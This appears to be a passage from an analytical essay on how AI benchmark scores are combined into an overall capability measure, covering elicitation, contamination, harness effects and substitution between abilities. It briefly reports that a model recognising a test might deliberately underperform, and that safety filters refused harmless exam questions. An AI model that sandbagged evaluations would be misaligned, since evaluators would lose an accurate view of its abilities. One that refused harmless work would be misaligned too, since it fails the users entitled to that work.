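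His argument therefore supports only the claim that a stricter rule inside the domains can't raise AGI-AUC above 24%. That doesn't make 24% an upper bound on how often GPT-5 would succeed at a randomly chosen task, or on how much useful work it could do.

### A system that works around its gaps

The best argument against reading a low total as an upper bound is that a system may not need the ability it lacks. Someone who forgets telephone numbers can keep an address book, and an AI system with no long-term memory can save notes to a file and read them the next day. A test that forbids notes gives the system a zero for memory, but with notes it may recall a user's grocery list correctly every time.

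In the three-skill example, suppose a tool handles the third part of a task correctly 95% of the time. The model's own score for that skill is still 40, but its success rate on tasks with all three parts could now reach 80%. The published mean of 70 would no longer be an upper bound, even though every task still combines all three demands, because the model can meet one of them with the tool instead of the matching ability.

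The effect on GPT-5's AGI-AUC could be much larger. If notes raised its long-term memory storage score to 30 out of 100, the score Fourati gave his hypothetical model, its AGI-AUC would be about 55, more than twice its supposed upper bound.

A system's strengths may also be greater than its scores show. The AGI Score stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so a model that far exceeds that level in mathematics still gets 100. Hendrycks and colleagues say that current AI is far smarter than well-educated people at some specific tasks. Ability above that level adds nothing to the total, but it may let the model work around a weakness. For example, a model that can read an entire codebase in minutes has less need to remember it from yesterday.

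Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this argument. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create a brittle illusion of generality. Models often use long context windows, which hold the text they can take in at once, as a substitute for long-term memory. This takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and doesn't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Searching documents can reduce false statements, but it doesn't enable a system to learn from its own experience. For the AGI Score, they therefore test the underlying abilities separately, so that a workaround doesn't obscure a missing ability.

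This is a good reason to give GPT-5 a zero for memory in a profile of its abilities, but a weaker reason to treat a total based on that zero as a limit on what the system can achieve. The objections to workarounds concern their cost, their reliability and how long they keep working, which all depend on the task. For example, a context window that fails after three weeks of work may be adequate for a task that takes an afternoon.

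## When the domain scores themselves are too low or too high

Fourati starts from the published domain scores, and no aggregation rule can correct a score that is wrong. A score can be too low because the evaluator tested the model badly, or too high because the model earned marks without having the ability. AI safety researchers worry mostly about scores that are too low, and they usually treat a test result as a lower bound on capability, which sounds like the opposite of Fourati's claim that a total is an upper bound.

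### Why safety researchers speak of lower bounds

Safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. A developer who argues that a model is safe to release because it failed those tests assumes that nobody else could get it to succeed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) reject that assumption in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that a success proves the model can do at least that much, while a failure proves little, because further training, better prompts or new software around the model might turn it into a success. Evaluators call drawing out a model's abilities elicitation, and Barnett and Thiergart say that no principled method exists for telling when it is complete.

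The main example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write past the end of its allotted memory. Project Naptime then ran the same model with different software around it, and the model exploited 71% of the buffer overflows at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

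*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had already warned that models sometimes have capabilities researchers have not noticed. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might learn a missing skill from material in its prompt, and that a model that can recognise a test might deliberately do badly on it.

If a model answers 60% of a question set correctly, an evaluator can expect a similar rate on other questions from the same set, but real tasks do not come from that set. A domain score is therefore a lower bound on a user's success rate only if the user's tasks are no harder than the test.

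### Two bounds on different things

The safety researchers' claim is about the scores that go into an average, and Fourati's is about the formula that combines them. Let x stand for a model's recorded scores and t for its true abilities, and suppose that poor elicitation is the only source of error, so that no recorded score is higher than the true one. For any exponent p below 1, with the same weights throughout:

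M_p(x) ≤ M_1(x), because a stricter rule never gives a higher total on the same scores

M_p(x) ≤ M_p(t), because raising a score never lowers a power mean

Both statements can be true at once, but neither inequality shows whether the published mean, M_1(x), is larger than the strict total of the true abilities, M_p(t). The upper-bound reading depends on that comparison.

The model with scores of 90, 80 and 40 has an arithmetic mean of 70 and a geometric mean of 66. If better elicitation raised the 40 to 45, the geometric mean would be 68.7, still below the published 70. If it raised the 40 to 60, the geometric mean would be 75.6. The geometric mean reaches 70 when the third score is 47.6, so if the weakest ability is underrated by eight points, the published average is no longer an upper bound.

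The same reasoning applies to GPT-5's AGI-AUC of 24%. If poor elicitation were the only error in its ten domain scores, 24% would be a *lower* bound on the AGI-AUC of its true abilities.

### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

Changing the software around a model can shift its score by much more than an eight-point error would. ARC-AGI-3, the test built on unfamiliar interactive games, compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two versions of this software, called harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses conversations that grow too long.

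| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The well-known scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results in their respective columns. At maximum effort in both, the gap is 36 points instead of 37. Effort changes the score by up to 45 points in the standard set-up and by about 3 with the adapter. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

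OpenAI had published the likely reason about five weeks before Astra's release, after investigating why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored poorly. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. Sol could still see recent moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again at every turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed long conversations, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

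The gap between the two set-ups persisted in the next generation of models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% with the adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the standard set-up and 97.5% with the adapter, so Astra's lead shrank from about 20 points to 2.5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest standard score, 81.2%, but comparing that with Argon's 97.5% would be comparing set-ups as much as models.

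Many reports made that mistake after Astra's launch, comparing its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the first figure came from the adapter and the second from the standard set-up. Constantin (2026) points this out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* and admits that her own outlet, The Next Web, had printed the comparison. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% in its opening paragraph.

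### The model or the system around it

Constantin's best evidence for her title is the bottom row of the table. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none than without the adapter at maximum effort.

Astra needed the adapter to reach 99.9%, but the score also depended on Astra's own ability, so "not the model" goes too far. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and the reasoning it preserves is Astra's. Much the same settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only to 38.3%. The comparison is rough because Sol was tested on the public games and Astra on ARC Prize's semi-private set, but a 60-point difference is hard to attribute to the choice of games.

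The two organisations disagree about which score an evaluator should prefer. OpenAI recommends testing its models with their earlier reasoning in view, because it trains and sells them to work that way. ARC Prize wants a comparison on equal terms and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through the minimal interface. It now publishes both results, labelled separately. OpenAI's position is stronger for a customer deciding what to buy. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can choose what is worth writing down needs the standard score, because the adapter makes that skill much less important.

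ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a set-up that let it write and run code, which it used to build planners, search programs and models of each game. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, since its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that ran on a single graphics card without internet access. Its agents tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on a public competition leaderboard, which is more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored with the minimal interface, though the conditions differ. Frieder credits the score to many design and training choices together, with no single component decisive.

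The scores discussed so far understate what a system can do. Scores can also overstate it, and then even the safety researchers' lower bound does not hold.

### Marks for questions already seen

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contain test questions or close copies of them. Evaluators often suspect it without being able to measure it. When GPT-6.2 Astra took first place on TasteVal, a benchmark of judgement in planning experiments, Mowshowitz (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026) could say only that the score "might involve some leakage".

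The obvious defence is to write new questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote theirs from scratch for a test of simple tasks, published about a fifth of them and kept the rest private. In 8% of the wrong answers they collected, a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, missing the detail that the question had changed. A model that solved the well-known version would have got full marks on a test that used it, which suggests how familiarity can raise scores elsewhere.

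A simple model shows what contamination does to a total. If a model has memorised a fraction c of a test's answers and gets a fraction s of the others right, then:

recorded score = c + (1 - c) × s

Contamination raises weak domain scores the most, so it makes a profile look more even as well as higher. If a model had memorised a quarter of the answers on every test, true scores of 90, 80 and 40 would become 92.5, 85 and 55. The arithmetic mean would rise by 7.5 points, from 70 to 77.5, and the geometric mean by 9.6, from 66.0 to 75.6. A stricter formula such as the geometric mean does not protect against this error, and in this example it makes the error larger.

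### What the marking adds or takes away

Benchmark software sends a model each question, cuts off the reply, finds the answer in it and marks it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited this software in eight cybersecurity benchmarks, using ten models and 48,662 questions, and found 15 recurring faults. One benchmark stopped each reply at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 begins with its reasoning, so the software cut it off before it had given an answer. Removing that stop and allowing enough room for the reasoning raised the model's score by 85.9 points.

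Defensible scoring methods usually give similar scores, but they occasionally give very different ones. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can let the model write a reply and look for its choice, or skip the reply and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options. Switching between these methods changed one model's score by 40.9 points, but the median change across the eight affected models was 2.8 points. Between different programs for finding the answer in a reply, the largest gap was 79.7 points and the median was 1.3.

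A score also depends on whether the evaluator counts replies that the grading program can't read. Suppose the program can read only 20 of a model's 100 replies, and 18 of those are right. The score is 18% if unreadable replies count as wrong and 90% if the evaluator leaves them out. Berriche and colleagues found a gap of this kind as large as 99.8 points.

Answer keys contain mistakes too. An automated check of 998 questions confirmed 238 errors, but the questions were chosen because most models disagreed with the key, so this error rate doesn't apply to the benchmarks as a whole. A wrong key lowers the score of a model that knows the answer and raises the score of one that repeats the mistake.

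When Berriche and colleagues ran all the benchmarks with one standardised set of programs, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. They present these programs as a tool for finding faults and don't claim that the new scores are correct.

Flawed tasks can also inflate scores on tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten such benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. In one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks, so a score of 38% there deserves no more credit than the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test.

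Caban also describes errors in both directions within one benchmark, a set of customer-service tasks in which another AI model plays the customer. Agents did worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones with the simulated customers than with real people.

### One success and sixteen

A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions. Opus wrongly believed that clicking teleported its character, but it could still finish the level by acting on that belief. The second level required it to push shapes into matching places. Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

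An evaluator who tested only the first level would have recorded a success. Barnett and Thiergart hold that a success conclusively establishes a capability. That is nearly right for the misuse they worry about, because an attacker can retry until something works and may not care why it did. But someone who relies on a model every day needs it to succeed every time.

Kelly and colleagues measured this second kind of ability. Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. They come in 136 families of four, an original and three close variants, and each model answered every question six times. For a question with c correct answers out of six, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all correct is:

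(number of ways to choose 4 from c) / (number of ways to choose 4 from 6)

If five of the six answers are correct, the single-try score is 83%. The chance that at least one of four draws is correct is 100%, but the chance that all four are correct is only 5/15, or 33%. The strictest score multiplies that last chance across the four questions of a family, so it requires 16 correct answers.

| Model | One try | All 4 tries at one question | At least 1 of 16 in a family | All 16 in a family |
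|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 100 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 100 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 99.3 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 98.8 | 18.6 |

The best five of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Counting one right answer in 16 as ability would have made Flash-Lite look almost equal to Astra.

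The single-try figures are valid estimates of how often a model gets one of these questions right, and are too high only as a measure of dependable skill. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, so it wasn't all bad luck. But failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants, so a general weakness, such as an inability to count, doesn't explain much of the shortfall.

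The exam makes models look less dependable than they would on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model on a panel had failed and allowed no tools. People also made mistakes. Four people each tried all 136 original questions, and all four were right on only 86 of them.

The exam also contains an error in the opposite direction, which lowers some scores. Anthropic's safety filters blocked some harmless questions, and Kelly and colleagues counted each refusal as a failure, which is reasonable if the score is meant to describe the product. Counting the refusals as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5's score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

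### What the errors do to a total

An error in one domain's score changes an arithmetic mean by the size of the error times the domain's weight. A small error changes a geometric mean by about that product times G/x, where G is the geometric mean and x is the domain's score. For a model whose true abilities are 90, 80 and 40, G/x is 0.7 in the strongest domain and 1.7 in the weakest.

Suppose a poor set-up lowers this model's score in its weakest domain by 10 points, and leaked questions raise its score in its strongest domain by 10 points.

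| Recorded scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 80, 40 (no error) | 70 | 66.0 |
| 90, 80, 30 (weakest too low) | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| 100, 80, 40 (strongest too high) | 73.3 | 68.4 |
| 100, 80, 30 (both errors) | 70 | 62.1 |
| 80, 80, 50 (both errors reversed) | 70 | 68.4 |

With both errors, the arithmetic mean is exactly right, even though two of the three scores are wrong. The geometric mean is almost 4 points too low. If the errors are swapped, so that the set-up lowers the strongest domain's score and the leak raises the weakest's, the arithmetic mean is still 70, but the geometric mean is 2.4 points too high.

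Two errors cancel in a geometric mean only if one score is too high by the same factor that the other is too low. Recording a 40 as 30 lowers that score by a quarter, so another score would have to be recorded a third too high to offset this. If the strongest domain's true score is 90, it would have to be recorded as 120, which is impossible on a scale that stops at 100.

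## Do strengths make up for weaknesses?

An evaluator with ten accurate domain scores still has to choose the exponent p. The right value depends on how far one ability can substitute for another. Economists use the same formula to answer this question about workers and machines.

### The exponent as a degree of substitution

A factory can often replace some of its workers with machines and produce as much as before. Economists model this with the CES production function, in which output is a weighted power mean of the inputs multiplied by a constant. CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution". The elasticity, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers, a firm that wants the same output at the lowest cost raises its ratio of machines to workers by about σ per cent. The exponent is:

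p = 1 - 1/σ

Abilities have no prices, but the formula also sets an exchange rate between them. With equal weights, a small loss in the weaker ability takes a gain in the stronger one that is larger by this factor:

exchange rate = (stronger score / weaker score)^(1 - p)

For a model with scores of 80 and 40, the rates are:

| p | σ | Points of the stronger ability that offset one point of the weaker |
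|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| -1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| -4 | 0.2 | 32 |
| minus infinity | 0 | No gain is enough |

Fourati's exponents range from -1 to 1, which covers every σ from 0.5 upwards. He doesn't estimate σ from data, and AGI-AUC weights all the exponents in the range equally. That is a reasonable response to not knowing σ, but experiments could narrow the range.

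The formula also gives every pair of abilities the same σ. A long context window can partly substitute for long-term memory, but it is hard to see how speed could substitute for vision. Economists handle such differences by nesting one CES function inside another. They combine the close substitutes first, using a high exponent, and then combine the result with the other inputs using a lower one.

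Suppose an evaluator believed that working memory was a perfect substitute for long-term storage. GPT-5's scores of 50 and 0 in those domains would become a joint memory score of 25 with the weight of both, and its geometric mean would rise from 16 to 51. The arithmetic is the same as for merging any two domains, but the evaluator would merge these because one can replace the other, whether or not psychologists class them together.

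### Estimating the exponent from mixed tasks

To estimate p, an evaluator could test a set of models on two abilities separately, then on tasks that need both. The best estimate is the value of p that brings the power mean of the separate scores closest to the scores on the mixed tasks.

Telling the arithmetic mean from the harmonic mean requires models with very uneven scores. If a model scores 75 and 70 on two skills tested separately, the arithmetic mean is 72.5 and the harmonic mean is 72.4, a difference too small for any realistic test to detect. With scores of 80 and 40, the means are 60 and 53.3.

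Mixed tasks may also be harder for reasons that have nothing to do with the weaker ability. The constant in the CES function, A, allows for this:

mixed score = A × M_p

If a model scores 80 and 40 on two abilities tested separately and 48 on tasks that mix them, the result fits both A = 1 with p = -3.3 and A = 0.8 with p = 1. Which pair is right affects what to improve, because a point gained in either ability raises the mixed score equally if p = 1, while a point in the weaker ability raises it about 20 times as much as a point in the stronger one if p = -3.3.

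We can estimate A from models whose two separate scores are equal, because the power mean of two equal scores is the same for every p. Once we know A, we can estimate p from models with very unequal scores. We can also estimate p by improving one ability at a time. If a model scores 80 and 40, and a point gained in the weaker ability raises the mixed score four times as much as a point gained in the stronger one, then p is -1. This estimate doesn't depend on A, because A multiplies both gains.

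### The weakest-link experiment

In *Law of the Weakest Link*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on seven abilities, including coding, reasoning, image recognition and the use of tools such as web browsers, and on seven pairs of these abilities. For example, a question about the rainfall trend in Tokyo over ten years requires both browsing and reasoning. Each ability and each pair had 100 prompts, 60 of them hard. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, using human experts' ratings of other replies as a guide, and the researchers converted the averages to a scale from 1 to 100.

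In 58 cases, a model's separate scores for the two abilities differed by more than three points. The score on tasks that mixed the two was below both separate scores in 38 of those cases. In the other 20, it was between them but closer to the lower one. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a model's weaker ability limits its performance on mixed tasks.

Their published scores make it possible to compare this explanation with a power mean. The table gives five cases.

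| Model | Abilities | Separate scores | Power mean, p from -1 to 1 | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Coding, reasoning | 69.6, 70.6 | 70.1 | 69.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Coding, long context | 74.0, 74.3 | 74.2 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Coding, long context | 69.2, 69.3 | 69.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Coding, tool use | 69.2, 47.9 | 56.6 to 58.5 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Reasoning, tool use | 69.3, 47.9 | 56.6 to 58.6 | 51.7 |

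The last two rows support a strict rule. If A is 1, they imply exponents of about -7 and -8, far below Fourati's range. The two smaller Llama 3.1 models were also tested on tool use, and across all six combinations the implied exponents run from about -3 to -17.

The second and third rows don't fit the weakest-link explanation, because the two abilities' scores differ by less than a point in each row. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still lost 8 points on the mixed tasks, and Llama lost 15. Every power mean of two scores lies between them, so no exponent can explain these drops unless A is below 1. If A were 0.89 for Llama's tool-use tasks, as it is for Claude's long-context coding, the arithmetic mean would predict Llama's score for coding with tools almost exactly.

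The penalty could come from combining abilities or from harder questions. Long-context coding includes writing and debugging code across a whole repository, and the researchers controlled for difficulty only by using the same proportions of easy, medium and hard prompts.

Two of the pairs avoid this problem. Zhong and colleagues tested reasoning in Spanish by translating the English reasoning prompts, so the questions were the same. The 17 models averaged 66.6 on the English version and 65.0 on the Spanish one. They averaged 71.0 on Spanish alone, but this did not raise their reasoning score. The 12 models that could take images averaged 61.3 on image recognition in English and 60.7 on the same prompts in Spanish, again with a Spanish score of about 71. The minimum predicts both results much better than the arithmetic mean does, which makes sense because fluent Spanish doesn't help a model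 solve a problem it can't solve in English.

### Improving one ability at a time

Zhong and colleagues also tested how changing one ability affected the mixed score. They had GPT-4o write sets of instructions for two models over 100 rounds of revision, with each set aimed at a single ability.

When given instructions for image recognition, Claude 3 Haiku gained 3.7 points in image recognition, its weaker ability, and lost 1.4 in reasoning. Its mixed score, on tasks that needed both abilities, rose by 4.6 points. When given instructions for reasoning, it gained 2.9 points in reasoning and lost 1.0 in image recognition, and its mixed score fell by 3.5. In ten of the 18 mixed scores examined, one ability had improved while the other had declined. In nine of those ten, the mixed score moved in the same direction as the weaker ability.

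A fall of 3.5 points is large for a one-point decline, even in the weaker ability. Each score comes from only 100 prompts, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. Gemini 1.5 Flash is also an exception. Its image recognition rose from 56.8 to 63.0 and its reasoning fell from 63.3 to 59.9, so its lower score improved by three points, but its mixed score barely changed. The direction of most results favours a low exponent, but their sizes are too erratic to estimate it.

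### Losing marks with no weak ability

Later experiments strengthen the case that combining tasks causes errors beyond those models make on the individual tasks. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) put several unrelated questions into one prompt, using only questions that a model had answered correctly in all three separate attempts. With ten questions per prompt, Claude Opus 5 got about 7% of them wrong on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and other models got more wrong.

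The questions were of the same kind and did not depend on each other, so a weak ability could not have limited a strong one. The paper's explanation is that models divide their reasoning effort badly between questions. Accuracy held up on two datasets that need little reasoning, which fits this account. Some of the loss may also come from how the questions were chosen. A model that solves a question nine times in ten has a 73% chance of passing all three attempts, and will sometimes fail the same question later even when it appears alone.

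Some tasks require a model to succeed at every part, so strength in one part can't make up for failure in another. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on combinations drawn from 36 constraints, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of words. It compared the share of replies that met every constraint with the product of the separate pass rates, which is the share expected if failures are independent. The actual share was 26 percentage points above the product with the fewest constraints, but only about one point above it with 12.

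If a model meets each of 12 constraints 90% of the time and failures are independent, it meets all 12 only 28% of the time. Every power mean of those pass rates, including the minimum, is 90%. For such tasks, even the strictest exponent gives too high a forecast unless the evaluator also accounts for the number of constraints. But the one-point gap is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. With pass rates of 70%, the product for 12 constraints is 1.4%, so joint success could be nearly double that and still be only about one point higher.

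Longer tasks give agents another way to fail. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that agents that make most individual tool calls correctly often fail the whole task, possibly because they have trouble noticing an early mistake and going back to fix it. If so, a single error can spoil the later steps even if the agent has every skill those steps require.

The skill that most limits performance can also change with the task and the model. *STaD* (2026) looked for the smallest set of reasoning steps that a model needed from researchers to finish a problem. On hard mathematics, models most often needed help turning a word problem into mathematics. On arithmetic with dates and times, no single skill blocked progress very often. Converting units was a major obstacle for three models and a minor one for a fourth. An exponent estimated from one kind of problem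 may therefore be wrong for another, even if the abilities have the same names.

### Substitution through workarounds

Zhong and colleagues tested models on one prompt and one reply at a time, which leaves little room for a system to reorganise its work. A firm that loses a worker this afternoon produces less, but over a year it can buy a machine to do the job. AI developers can likewise let a system save notes, search documents or keep more text in view, so the elasticity for a finished product may be much higher than the experiments suggest.

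Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They object to the costs and limits of long context windows, and also to document search, because it hides two gaps. The model can't reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and it has no private memory that it can update with new experience. Search makes up for some of the first gap but not the second. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

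Another worry is that someone who mistakes a workaround for a real ability may conclude that AGI is closer than it is. The reply is that users care about results. A person who asks for yesterday's grocery list doesn't care whether the system remembers it or reads it from a file. An analyst who ignored the system's ability to use the file would underestimate how soon it could do useful work.

Both sides could be right about different jobs. For the grocery list, saved notes are an almost perfect substitute for memory, and p is near 1. For a project that builds on weeks of experience, p is lower, because the system may have too many notes to search well or may not have written down something that later proved important. An evaluator could measure how well notes replace memory by running the same tasks with and without them, on jobs lasting from an hour to a month. Finding the job length at which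 notes stop helping would teach the evaluator more about the missing memory than fitting any single exponent to all ten domains.

Better software around a model can make up for much of what the model lacks, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed, but keeping track of one game is a much smaller task than replacing a month's memory.

### One factor behind many scores

Other researchers question whether benchmarks measure separate abilities. If a single underlying quality drives all the scores, their average is an estimate of that quality, and it makes little sense to ask how one ability substitutes for another.

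David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found evidence of such a quality in a 2024 study of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.73, and one general factor explained 65.6% of the differences in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar factor using newer data, as did Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) found a general factor for creative tasks such as storytelling and humour, which correlated with knowledge and reasoning but was distinct from both.

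| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Beaty and colleagues | 83 | 67 creativity datasets in six domains | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |

In people, the first factor typically explains 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer.

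A simple version of the model behind these studies treats each score as a combination of the general factor, g, and something specific to the test:

x_i = λ_i g + e_i

Here λ_i is the loading, which measures how strongly test i reflects the factor, and e_i is everything else. When an evaluator averages many tests, the e_i terms partly cancel out, because some are positive and others negative, and g remains. Ilić and Gignac found an average loading of 0.81, which is also the correlation between a typical test and g when scores are standardised. The average of ten such tests would have a correlation of 0.97 with g, provided their e_i terms were unrelated.

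An average of this kind is an estimate of g that may be too high or too low, so it isn't an upper bound. The minimum is a worse estimate, because the lowest score is often the lowest partly by bad luck. Suppose a model's true level is 60 in all ten domains and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The arithmetic mean will be 60 on average, but the minimum will be about 52. Krakauer's results also support equal weights. The five benchmarks in that analysis have almost identical loadings, so the factor is close to an ordinary average of the standardised scores.

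### What the factor leaves out

The common factor may reflect how companies build models more than how abilities work together. Krakauer points out that companies design newer models to be better than older ones at everything, train on overlapping text, and aim for high scores on well-known benchmarks. Suppose older models average 40 on each of two benchmarks and an equal number of newer ones average 80. If scores within each generation have a standard deviation of 5 points and are uncorrelated between the two benchmarks, the correlation across all the models is still 0.94.

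Krakauer looked for such effects by comparing periods. On four benchmarks, the first factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Companies began to sell models that reason at length before answering in that later period. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend. The correlation between HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, was only 0.04.

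Other studies find patterns that a single factor doesn't capture. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports that one factor fits the benchmarks it examined, but that some pairs, such as two tests with mathematical content, remain correlated after accounting for that factor. The paper also cites earlier work that needed three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

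Factor analysis can only use differences between models, which is the more serious limitation for the AGI Score. If every model scores zero on a test, the test has no correlation with anything and drops out of the analysis. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero in long-term memory storage, so a study of those two could provide no information about the domain that has the greatest effect on Fourati's total. A high general factor also doesn't mean that each model has an even profile. Ten models could all be 60 points better at mathematics than at vision and still rank in the same order on both.

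The factor studies therefore give a good reason to use an arithmetic mean for ranking models on ordinary text benchmarks, but they don't show whether a model with no long-term memory can finish a job that needs it.

### People with uneven scores

Fourati cites psychology to argue that intelligence requires balance. He says an overall intelligence score reflects consistent adequacy across abilities, and that extreme imbalance usually comes with functional impairment. But psychologists calculate full-scale IQ from a sum of subtest scores, so a strength can make up for a weakness. Lenhard and Daseking (2022), in *Accounting for Intraindividual Profiles in the Wechsler Intelligence Scales Improves the Prediction*, call this a compensation model and contrast it with a deficit model, in which the lowest ability limits performance.

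Many test manuals tell psychologists to disregard the full-scale IQ when someone's scores are very uneven. Slaughter (2023), in *Structural and Incremental Validity of the Full-Scale IQ*, reviews the evidence and finds little support for this advice. In 2007, Watkins and colleagues found that full-scale IQ predicted school achievement in several groups of children, including 460 in special education. Neither the unevenness of the children's scores nor its interaction with IQ added significantly to the prediction. McGill (2016), in *Invalidating the Full Scale IQ Score in the Presence of Significant Factor*, studied 1,209 people with uneven scores and found that their separate abilities added only trivial amounts to the prediction once the overall score was known.

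Slaughter then tested 1,211 college students being evaluated at a university clinic. Of these, 616 had uneven profiles, defined as a gap of at least 23 points between their highest and lowest index scores. Full-scale IQ still accounted for a large share of the differences in these students' achievement. The four index scores together improved the prediction significantly, but each one alone added very little.

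The evidence is mixed. In an earlier study by McGill, the separate abilities added more predictive value as profiles became more uneven, especially for reading. Lenhard and Daseking found the clearest signs of a bottleneck in a sample of 2,570 German-speaking children. They selected the 10% with the largest gaps between general reasoning and a combined score for working memory and speed. The table shows how much of the variation in primary-school grades each predictor explained.

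| | Full-scale IQ, normal gap | Full-scale IQ, large gap | Best model, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.5% | 10.5% | 18.6% |
| German | 20.2% | 6.7% | 13.2% |

In the large-gap group, the best model for mathematics relied most on the lower of the two scores, as a deficit model would predict. For German, working memory and speed were the best predictor. But only 64 primary-school children had such large gaps, and the fall in IQ's predictive power narrowly missed statistical significance in both subjects. In secondary school, where 199 children had large gaps, full-scale IQ predicted grades almost as well for them as for the others.

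These results weaken Fourati's appeal to psychology, because the usual additive score still works when a person's abilities are quite uneven. But they can't show that it would work for a profile as uneven as GPT-5's. Scores of 105 and 82 count as uneven in Slaughter's study, but they put a person at about the 63rd and 12th percentiles, which is a common profile with both abilities intact. GPT-5 has domain scores of 100 and 0, where zero means failing every task. No sample of schoolchildren or students contains many people who, like GPT-5, can't form any new long-term memories.

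Predicting grades is also a weak test of whether strengths make up for weaknesses. In every subgroup that Lenhard and Daseking examined, a child's lowest ability score correlated above 0.90 with full-scale IQ. When two predictors are that similar, full-scale IQ can predict grades well even if the lowest ability limits the child.

### The match with ARC-AGI-2

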